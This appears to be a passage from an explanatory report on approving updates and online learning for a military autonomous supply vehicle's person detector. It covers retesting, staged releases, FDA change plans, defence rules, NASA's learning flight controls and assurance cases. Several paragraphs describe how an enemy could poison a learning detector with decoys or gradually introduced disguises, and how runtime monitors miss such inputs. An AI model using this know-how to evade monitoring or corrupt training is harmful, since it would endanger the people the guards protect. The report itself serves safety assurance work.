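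2. Follow the links in the assurance case from each item on the list to the claims that rely on it.
3. Repeat the tests and proofs behind those claims, and look for new defeaters.
4. Recalculate the risk, and send it to a more senior official if the level has risen.

For the supply vehicle, this means the engineers do not have to repeat the brake tests or the guard's 3,000 encounters. They still need to test the detector again and check whether the guard picks up the people the new version misses.

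Engineers cannot use the analysis to narrow the work much further. In a conventional program, they can often show that changing the horn's code does not affect the brakes' code. Every weight in the detector can affect its output for every image, so developers who added only pictures of people lying down still have to retest it on people in other positions. The autonomy guidebook recommends code isolation, which keeps critical software separate so that changes to non-critical parts need less testing. This would let the army update the vehicle's route display with less testing, but it would not reduce testing for changes to the detector, which is critical.

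If developers test every version on the same images and keep the one that scores best, they gradually fit the detector to those images, and its score rises faster than its real performance. The programme therefore needs a fixed set of images for comparing versions and a supply of images that the developers have never seen. The department's AI guidebook recommends keeping test data from the whole development history, because old results remain relevant to later evaluations. It also advises testers to measure worst-case behaviour separately from average behaviour, although they still have to work out which cases are the worst.

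### Reusing proofs after a small change

If engineers have proved something about the old network, they may be able to keep the proof. The tiny speed controller described earlier had the formula s = 12 − p − q, where p and q lie between 0 and 3, and a verifier showed that its speed never exceeds 10 m/s. Suppose the safety limit is 10.5 m/s, which leaves a margin of 0.5, and retraining changes the formula to:

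s′ = 12.2 − p − 1.05q

The new speed minus the old one is 0.2 − 0.05q, which is never more than 0.2. The new speed therefore cannot exceed 10.2 m/s, and the engineers do not have to split the problem into cases again. If the difference could be more than 0.5, they would need a new proof.

A verifier can use the proof for an old network as a starting point for checking the updated one. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that records how the verifier divided up the problem for the old network, drops the divisions that helped little, and reuses the rest on the new one. On average, the tool was 3.8 times faster than starting again for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and 2.4 times faster for networks that classify small images.

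Those savings are useful, but the updates were mainly small, such as storing the weights less precisely. Retraining on thousands of new images can change the weights much more, and the old divisions may then be of little help. Reuse also leaves the proof's scope unchanged. If the old proof covered small changes to photographs of people without loads, a faster proof about the same photographs would not reveal the problem with crates.

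### Staged release and rollback

The army can also limit how many vehicles receive an update until it knows more about how the update performs. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many could not start properly, so technicians had to repair them by hand. The company later began releasing such updates in stages.

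For the supply vehicle, the safest first stage is to install the new detector beside the old one and record its output without letting it control the brakes. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each drive ten hours a day and together meet about 1,000 people a day, 100 of them carrying loads. In a month they would meet 3,000 people carrying loads, and the new detector would miss about nine. The old detector should find at least six of those nine, so the disagreement would appear in the records while the old detector still controlled the brakes. People missed by both detectors would appear in the records only if the radar detected them or a nearby soldier noticed them.

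The next stage might give ten vehicles the new detector and let it control the brakes. Together they would meet only ten people a day and need 300 days to meet 3,000, so this stage is better at revealing crude faults, such as software that freezes, than rare misses. Ordinary checks on the computer would not find those misses either, because a model can get worse while measures such as processor and memory use stay normal (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*).

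Rollback means restoring the previous version. It cannot undo harm the fault has already caused. Each vehicle has to keep the old weights and be able to load them even if the new software will not start. The old approval must also still apply, which it may not if technicians have replaced the camera since the update. In wartime, if the army updated the detector because the enemy had found a pattern that hides people from it, rolling back would restore that weakness.

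### Approving a class of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get some changes approved in advance. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to do this in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for devices with AI two years later. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in it without a new submission, provided it follows the plan and the results meet the agreed criteria.

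The plan has three parts. A version for the supply vehicle might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the FDA expects | Possible content for the supply vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Retraining the same network on new images from the same camera, for use on dry, fenced roads |
| Modification protocol | Methods for managing data, retraining, testing against acceptance criteria, and releasing the update | 3,000 staged encounters without a miss for each listed group of people, then a month of running beside the old detector |
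| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others, and how the manufacturer will control them | A check that the guard picks up the people the new detector misses, and a recalculated risk level |

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer could plan to make a scanner's software more accurate, but would normally need a new submission to use it for a different disease. Similarly, the army's plan could not cover driving on wet roads.

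An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training to take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and required a protocol for future changes, including the measures and acceptance criteria for testing them. Most AI devices the FDA has authorised still have no such plan.

A military system would lack several of the conditions that make this reasonable. An enemy, unlike a patient, will look for whatever the latest detector misses, so the update an army most needs may be one that nobody could describe a year earlier. Hospitals can have specialists label new scans, but there may be nobody who knows what was in a picture from a road under fire, and a person whom every sensor missed may leave no record. A cardiologist still assesses the images from Caption Guidance, whereas the supply vehicle has half a second before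 it must begin to brake.

Approval of updates is also less independent in the US military than at the FDA. The FDA neither makes devices nor needs them for its own operations, and it can stop a company from selling one. In the US military, the officials who accept risk belong to the same organisation as the programme that wants the update. Secrecy prevents outsiders from noticing a pattern of failures across several systems.

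These objections are weakest for the kind of change in the table. An army that runs supply vehicles on its own fenced roads in peacetime controls the conditions, can stage as many encounters as it needs, and can ask an independent test team to check that each update followed the plan. It could suspend the plan when fighting starts or when the vehicles move to a new region.

### What American defence rules require after a change

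American defence rules have no direct equivalent of the FDA's plan for a learned component. Under MIL-STD-882E, the programme office must keep looking for hazards after fielding and take account of changes to software, users and missions. If it finds a new hazard, or a higher risk level for a known one, an official must formally accept the new risk. A programme office that looked only at the supply vehicle's average score would conclude that the risk had fallen, so it would not ask the component acquisition executive to accept the risk at the depot.

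Directive 3000.09 has more detailed rules for weapons. The autonomy guidebook reprints them and recommends them as good practice for unarmed systems too. After the first operational tests, any further change must go through appropriate verification and testing to ensure critical safety features have not got worse. The programme should use automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible. It must also monitor the system for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests.

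Some of these rules fit conventional software better than a neural network. The tests must identify any new "operating states", and the director of operational testing can order extra tests for each new or revised state. A change in how the weapon moves between states may mean testing the whole system again. If these rules applied to the supply vehicle, its states might be driving, braking and waiting. Retraining the detector adds no states and leaves the written rules for moving between states unchanged, but it can change which people the vehicle brakes for. The general requirement to test any change still applies, but the programme has to decide what testing is appropriate.

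The directive also requires tests to confirm that a weapon's AI can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". A programme must therefore be able to change its model quickly and show that each change is safe.

The AI guidebook warns that fixed test configurations are "a thing of the past" for systems with continual retraining. After a deliberate change to a model, a programme may need to update its data and performance measures, validate the model again and renew its certification under Directive 3000.09. The programme therefore has to keep test teams and facilities that a conventional programme would close after fielding. The framework by Kapusta and colleagues treats retraining as a common modification that needs a formal request and a review. It leaves each programme to define the "major system changes" that require reassessment. The retrained detector shows why the size of the change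 in the average score would be a poor criterion.

A newer instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), encourages programmes to reuse software and deliver it faster. Harper reports that parts of the department must check that each AI capability meets its performance benchmarks before deployment, and keep monitoring the capability in operation. A person must review and approve any change that AI writes to safety-critical software. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. Similar records for the detector would help engineers find which images caused it to miss people carrying loads.

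### Continuous authorisation and weekly updates

For cybersecurity risk, the Pentagon already approves a process instead of each new version. Software on a military network normally needs an authority to operate, in which an official accepts the cybersecurity risk of running it. According to a working group's guide cited by FedTech (2025), a first authorisation takes six months to three years and sometimes costs over $1.5 million per system. The wait is often the longest step in deploying software, according to C4ISRNET's *How achievable is the continuous authority to operate model* (2024). In 2025 the Pentagon's acting chief information officer announced a faster route that would use AI tools, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Authorization to Operate*.

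With a continuous authority to operate, a team can release new versions without seeking a new authorisation each time. The US Defense Department's aim, set out in its *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria*, is to deploy software faster while improving security. It published an implementation guide in April 2024, MeriTalk reports. The U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024) lists four components:

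- An existing authority to operate.
- A certified development pipeline, meaning a set of largely automated tools that every version must pass through.
- A process for managing releases.
- Continuous monitoring of the software in use, with alerts and active defence against attacks.

Programmes on the department's software acquisition pathway must deliver new capabilities at least once a year and can release security fixes between deliveries, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*.

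A pipeline could apply the same idea to the supply vehicle's detector by running each new version on recorded encounters and blocking the update if it missed more people in any listed group than the current one. Nirujan and colleagues describe automatic gates of this kind in their review of 44 studies, but found that few studies had tested such mechanisms in realistic use. A gate also checks only the listed groups. If the list had no category for people carrying loads, the gate would pass the new detector because the detector misses 30% fewer people overall. A continuous authority to operate covers only cybersecurity, so another official would still have to accept the risk of a collision.

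Military models can change faster than approval boards can meet. Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to find objects in drone video, began using its software in the field in late 2017. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw it, told Defense One that a new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals, so it was important to refine the algorithm in the first five days. The US Navy's Project AMMO updates the models that underwater drones use to recognise objects such as mines. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, reported that new tools had cut update time from about six months to days. Neither account gives the number of updates that made a model worse at something. Maven's output went to human analysts, who could catch some mistakes before anyone acted on them.

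If the supply vehicle's developers released an update every week and the board met every three months, 13 versions would be ready for each meeting. The board could approve only the latest one, but soldiers would then wait up to three months for a fix that took a week to write. Alternatively, the board could set the limits for each group of people and let a more junior official, advised by an independent test team, approve updates within them. Any update outside the limits or the operating domain would go back to the board.

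Even this would leave little time for testing. At one staged encounter a minute, 3,000 encounters for each of the three groups would take 150 of the week's 168 hours on one track. With 20 groups, the army would need six tracks running day and night. Each test also has a 5% chance of passing a detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit. If ten of the year's 52 updates had that miss rate, the chance of at least one passing would be about 40%.

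Small losses can also accumulate. If each version were allowed to miss up to 2% more people carrying loads than the one before, the miss rate could almost triple in a year even though every update followed the rule. The pipeline should therefore compare every update with the version the board last approved, as well as with the one it replaces.

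## Approving systems that keep learning in operation

A board can compare a new detector with the last approved one only if somebody sends it a new version. With online learning, there may be no distinct new version to send. Suppose each of an army's 1,000 supply vehicles adjusts its detector's weights after every journey, using the images it has just recorded. After a month, the army has 1,000 slightly different detectors. The testers examined none of them, and nobody has reviewed how they differ from the approved one.

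*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Air Force's research laboratory, proposes a way to approve systems that keep learning in operation. In a companion volume, Tate and colleagues write that these systems are difficult to approve because their behaviour changes over time. The same input can produce a different output because the system has changed its own parameters. For example, an autonomous aircraft whose brakes overheat on landing might learn to approach more slowly, brake more gently and use more runway. That could be an improvement, but an official who had approved the aircraft for short runways would have done so based on how it landed before.

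### A changed detector or a changed road

An approval can stop being valid even when the detector is frozen, as happened when shelling made soldiers crawl. Only the share of people crawling had changed, so testers could recalculate the risk from the old test results. If the detector keeps learning, its collision rates for standing and crawling people also change, and the old results no longer apply.

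When a frozen detector fails, the army also learns something about the whole fleet, because every vehicle has the same weights. If each vehicle learns separately, one vehicle's failure to detect a person is much weaker evidence about the other 999.

Online learning also gives an enemy a new way to attack. Tate and colleagues warn that an adversary could "teach" a system bad habits while little is at stake and exploit them later. For instance, an enemy could leave bundles shaped like sleeping people on the road for several weeks. Soldiers would override the vehicle each time it stopped for a bundle, and the detector might learn to ignore such shapes.

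### What the standards leave out

Civil aviation has mostly set online learning aside. The draft standard ARP6983/ED-324, for example, focuses on frozen models. In NASA's recommendations on certifying learned components, Agogino and colleagues also focus on static networks, but they do so to limit the report's scope and do not argue that online learning is impossible to certify. They add that developers usually find it convenient to gather data in service, retrain offline and replace the old static model with the new one.

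A frozen model also suits the way certifiers work. Learning assurance leads up to tests of a finished model on images that were not used to develop it, and a model that keeps learning has no final version to test.

The American military rules have no separate procedure for online learning. Read strictly, Directive 3000.09's rule on testing later changes would require daily testing of a weapon that adjusted its weights every day. In 2016, Tate and colleagues judged that progress in testing was not yet enough to support fielding systems that can learn.

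### NASA's learning flight controls

Ten years earlier, NASA had flown a system that learned in flight. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, trace NASA's programme with Boeing from 1999 to 2009. The first networks only estimated how a modified F-15 responded to its controls. In 2003, the system updated these estimates during flight, but the flight controls did not make full use of them. From 2006, learning networks directly changed the commands to the control surfaces.

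The aim was to help a pilot control a damaged aircraft. Conventional software compared the aircraft's response with the response the pilot should have got, and corrected the difference. Three networks, for roll, pitch and yaw, learned to add a further correction:

correction = WᵀB

dW/dt = −G(ZB + L|Z|W)

B combines sensor readings and control commands, and W holds the weights. Z measures the error in the aircraft's response, so the weights change faster when the error is large. G sets the speed of learning, and L stops the weights from growing too large.

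Several mechanisms restricted the learning. The networks ignored small errors, and engineers capped the size of the weights. If the aircraft left a set range of speeds, heights, angles or accelerations, it returned to its conventional controls.

Those fixed limits were not enough in a fault simulated in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009), in which a network suddenly commanded a hard pitch up. The limits disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. The engineers added a "floating limiter", a window that follows the network's command at a restricted speed. The command can change freely inside the window. If it keeps pushing against the edge, the limiter slows it down and stops the network's learning. If this continues for a fraction of a second, the aircraft returns to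 conventional control. In the same simulated fault, the limiter kept the peak to about 2.3 g.

Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, report what happened when two pilots flew with simulated faults in 2006. The pilots rated how easily they could control the aircraft on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. These four results show how mixed the ratings were:

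| Simulated fault and task | Pilot | Learning off | Learning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable nose surfaces, holding formation | A | 3 | 2 |
| Unstable nose surfaces, holding formation | B | 4 | 2 |
| Tail surface jammed at its normal setting, aiming at a turning aircraft | A | 5 | 3 |
| Tail surface jammed two degrees off, aiming at a turning aircraft (pitch only) | B | 2 | 5 |

When a tail surface was jammed, learning tended to make the aircraft more prone to pitch oscillations sustained by the pilot's own corrections. Learning did no harm when there was no fault. The conventional controls already handled many of the faults well, which made the networks' contribution hard to measure.

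The pilots were also judging an aircraft that changed while they flew it. Pilot A found that it handled much better after about 30 seconds in formation, when the weights had shifted. In another test, pilot B kept revising a rating, possibly for the same reason.

Engineers set the limiter's window according to the type and size of the fault they were about to simulate, information that no guard would have in a real emergency. Bomben and colleagues also thought the amount of tuning they needed "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". Later versions did better, according to Emami and colleagues. In 2009, NASA began a new project to find simpler adaptive controls that engineers could verify.

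The supply vehicle's detector would be harder to train safely than these networks. The F-15 could immediately measure how far its response was from the desired one, but the detector gets no signal when it misses a person. If it learns from its own labels, it may label a crawling soldier as a rock and become more confident in that error.

### Four ways to approve a moving target

Researchers have proposed several ways round the problem, which differ mainly in what an authority would approve:

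| Approach | What the authority approves | What happens as the system learns |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Competence shown in tests, for stated tasks and conditions | Testers examine the system again at intervals or after warning signs |
| Dynamic certification | A list of permitted uses and places | Regulators and designers revise the list as evidence arrives |
| Dynamic assurance case | An argument linked to operating data | New data strengthen or weaken its claims |
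| Fixed run-time guard | Limits on what the system may do | The approval stands while the guard and its assumptions hold |

### Licensing a machine like a driver

A driving licence covers certain vehicles and rests on evidence such as a road test. Tate and colleagues would license an autonomous system in a similar way:

1. The programme writes down what the system must do and must never do.
2. It gathers evidence from proofs, tests, earlier approvals of the same parts and experience in similar conditions.
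3. An authority licenses the system for the tasks and conditions that the evidence supports, including limits on how much it may learn.
4. Monitors compare its behaviour in service with an independent standard.
5. Testers examine it again periodically, or when the monitors find a growing mismatch. The authority can then widen the licence, narrow it or recall the system, and may be able to reset it to the state in which the army first fielded it.

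A reconnaissance drone might first get a licence to fly in light winds over flat ground. Later licences could cover strong winds or obstacles, but not both at once until further tests justified it.

Renewing approval for the supply vehicles would take an enormous amount of testing. A vehicle that drives ten hours a day meets about 30 people a month. Showing again that its detector misses at most one person in 1,000 takes 3,000 staged encounters, 100 times as many as it has in a month. For a fleet of 1,000 separately trained vehicles, each renewal would take 3 million encounters, or nearly six years on one track at one a minute. The army could merge what the vehicles learn into a single detector and test that, but this would be ordinary retraining with a frozen release.

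The monitoring step also has a gap. Tate and colleagues call the independent standard a "normative oracle" and compare its parts to an answer key, a grader and a score. An oracle can easily detect that a vehicle is stuck, but to detect that the system missed a person, it needs separate evidence that the person was there. The framework is a research proposal, and its 2016 description includes no trial on a learning system.

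### Widening permission in stages

Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, would have designers and regulators keep revising a list of approved uses and contexts, such as "carry ammunition" on "dry, fenced roads". They compare this to drug approval, where a medicine first gets limited use under close supervision. Testing has three stages:

- **Early-phase testing** uses models and laboratory trials to find problems while the design is still cheap to change.
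- **Transitional testing** puts the system into real surroundings under close control, and deliberately looks for conditions in which it fails.
- **Confirmatory testing** allows the approved uses under heavy monitoring, which the army could reduce as evidence accumulated.

A programme can go back a stage when its designers learn something new. In the worked example, a delivery drone must land wherever it is if it loses its radio link, and it might land on a delivery robot below. The researchers modelled the streets as a small grid and calculated the route plan most likely to deliver the package without a crash, given the chance of losing the link (p₁) and the chance of regaining it (p₂). If p₁ and p₂ are equal, the drone succeeds at least about 93% of the time. If later tests show that they differ, the designers recalculate with both values.

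The results can then become conditions of approval. Designers might allow flights only where p₁ is at most 0.15, a limit the drone could meet in a suburb but perhaps not among concrete buildings. If the drone can land on rooftops in the city, the model contains a plan that succeeds whatever the two values are. That plan may involve very long waits, so the designers would have to add the battery to the model.

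The example shows how a regulator could turn a calculation into an operating limit. But the evidence comes from a grid with two robots, and the drone follows a calculated plan and does not learn. If a vehicle kept learning, its weights would have changed by the time it reached a village, so good results on a fenced road would describe an earlier version of it. Each stage would need new tests of the detector as well as of the new road.

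### Updating the argument from operating data

In a dynamic assurance case, some claims depend on measurements that continue after approval. For the supply vehicle, engineers could proceed as follows:

1. They link the claim "the detector misses at most one person in 1,000" to the vehicles' records.
2. Software counts each person whom the radar found and the detector missed.
3. It recalculates the support for the claim and for every claim above it.
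4. If the support falls below a set level, the vehicle slows down or the board reviews the approval.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, build a confidence model for part of this process, using the example of a self-parking car that has to detect pedestrians. They work backwards from a possible collision to conditions that could contribute to it, such as fog, darkness, rain and speed. A Bayesian network combines these conditions with uncertainty about the data and the model. During a drive, the network uses current readings to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

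They also use software to refine the boundaries of the operating domain from simulations. Someone should check these refinements, because the rules as published place a car driving at 60 km/h in dry weather, with two kilometres of visibility and certain lighting, both inside and outside the domain. A solver could find that contradiction instantly, but it could not determine which rule is right.

The assurance argument can be updated only with what the system records. If both sensors miss a person who jumps out of the way, the software records no failure, and a month of such encounters could increase confidence in a false claim.

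### Learning inside fixed limits

Engineers used the fourth approach on the F-15. They verified the limits and let the networks change within them, so new weights did not need a new approval. The army could approve the supply vehicle's radar guard, brakes and a maximum speed in the same way, and let the detector learn.

This works for harm that a guard can express as a measurable limit, such as distance, speed or acceleration, but not for misidentifying a person. If an armed version of the vehicle mistook a medic for an enemy soldier, its speed, position and aim could all be within their limits. To detect the mistake, a guard would need its own recogniser, which could also misidentify the medic. Zheng and colleagues make a related point about systems that reason from a list of objects identified in camera images. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, the reasoning can be logically correct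 and the vehicle can still hit them.

Learning can also weaken the case for the guard even when the guard itself doesn't change. Suppose that among 100,000 people the detector misses 100, and the radar catches all but one of those. The detector learns from the 99 corrections and stops making those mistakes. Its miss rate falls a hundredfold, to one in 100,000, but the person it still misses is the one the radar misses too, so the collision rate is still one in 100,000. A board that multiplied the detector's new miss rate by the radar's miss rate of one in 1,000 would calculate one in 100 million.

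### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs is meant to warn the vehicle before the detector makes a mistake. One common method records the network's internal response to each training image. During a drive, the monitor measures how far the response to a new image is from the recorded ones and raises an alarm if the distance passes a threshold. Another method runs several separately trained networks and checks whether their outputs disagree.

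A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar images but causes more false alarms. If the supply vehicle examined ten images a second and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 1,000, the monitor would raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average, or 360 times in a ten-hour day. Engineers could require several flagged images in a row before an alarm is raised, but a harmless shadow may stay in view for several seconds and still trigger one.

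In the runway experiment by Asaadi and colleagues, false alarms and misses each ranged from 0% to 20%, depending on the test. These rates are only a rough guide, because the experiment tested such a monitor only as part of a larger confidence measure. An army could not assume that rates measured in one kind of weather would hold in another.

The detector can also be correct on unfamiliar images and make mistakes on familiar ones. For example, it may easily find a soldier in a new uniform but miss one carrying a type of crate that appears in hundreds of training images.

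With online learning, a monitor can also decide which images the system learns from. Tate and colleagues list such filters among the checks for adaptive systems. But a strict filter would reject images of the new conditions that the vehicle most needs to learn about. If the monitor also adds new images to its record of familiar ones, an enemy could introduce a disguise gradually, so that each day's images looked much like those from the day before.

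### When to withdraw an approval

In 2026 Zheng and colleagues called for "continuous assurance cases", in which evidence from use can strengthen, challenge or invalidate a claim. They distinguish between kinds of change. A shift in the weather may invalidate an alarm threshold without making the system unsafe. A new component may need only local checks if it still meets the guarantees that other parts rely on. They treat the rules for revising the argument as an open research problem. Those rules would have to include how much contrary evidence is enough to withdraw an approval.

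Suppose the army counts how many people the detectors miss in each 3,000 encounters, which takes a fleet of 1,000 vehicles about three days. The approval allows one miss in 1,000, so a detector exactly at the limit averages three. The table gives the chance that each possible rule would withdraw the approval at a single check:

| Misses that trigger withdrawal | True rate 1 in 1,000 (allowed) | True rate 1 in 500 | True rate 1 in 200 |
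|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| 4 | 35% | 85% | Almost 100% |
| 8 | 1% | 26% | 98% |

The first rule would ground almost any fleet, and the last would usually fail to catch a detector whose miss rate had doubled. Repeated checks make the choice harder, because over a year even the last rule has about a 77% chance of withdrawing approval from a detector exactly at the limit. The chance would be about 2% if the detector normally missed only one person in 2,000, so a programme should field a system that performs better than the limit by some margin.

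Deaths are too rare for a count like this. Suppose a board is 95% confident that the fleet kills one person per million encounters, and someone dies in the first 10,000. If the only alternative is a rate of one in 100,000, the board's doubt should rise from 5% to about a third under Bayes' theorem. If the alternative is one in 10,000, it should rise to 77%. The board therefore has to decide in advance which worse rates it considers plausible. In Diemert's 2026 method, engineers agree on the criteria for deployment before they assess the evidence, and they could set criteria for withdrawal in the same way.

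If the army withdraws approval, it could first stop the learning, as the F-15's limiter did, then restore the approved weights, and restrict or ground the vehicles if that failed. Stopping every vehicle immediately could put drivers back on a road under attack. Restoring the weights will not help if the road has changed rather than the detector. To check which has changed, the army could keep 100 of its 1,000 vehicles on the frozen, approved detector. If only the learning vehicles start missing more people, the learning is probably at fault, although the 100 vehicles would need a month to encounter 3,000 people.
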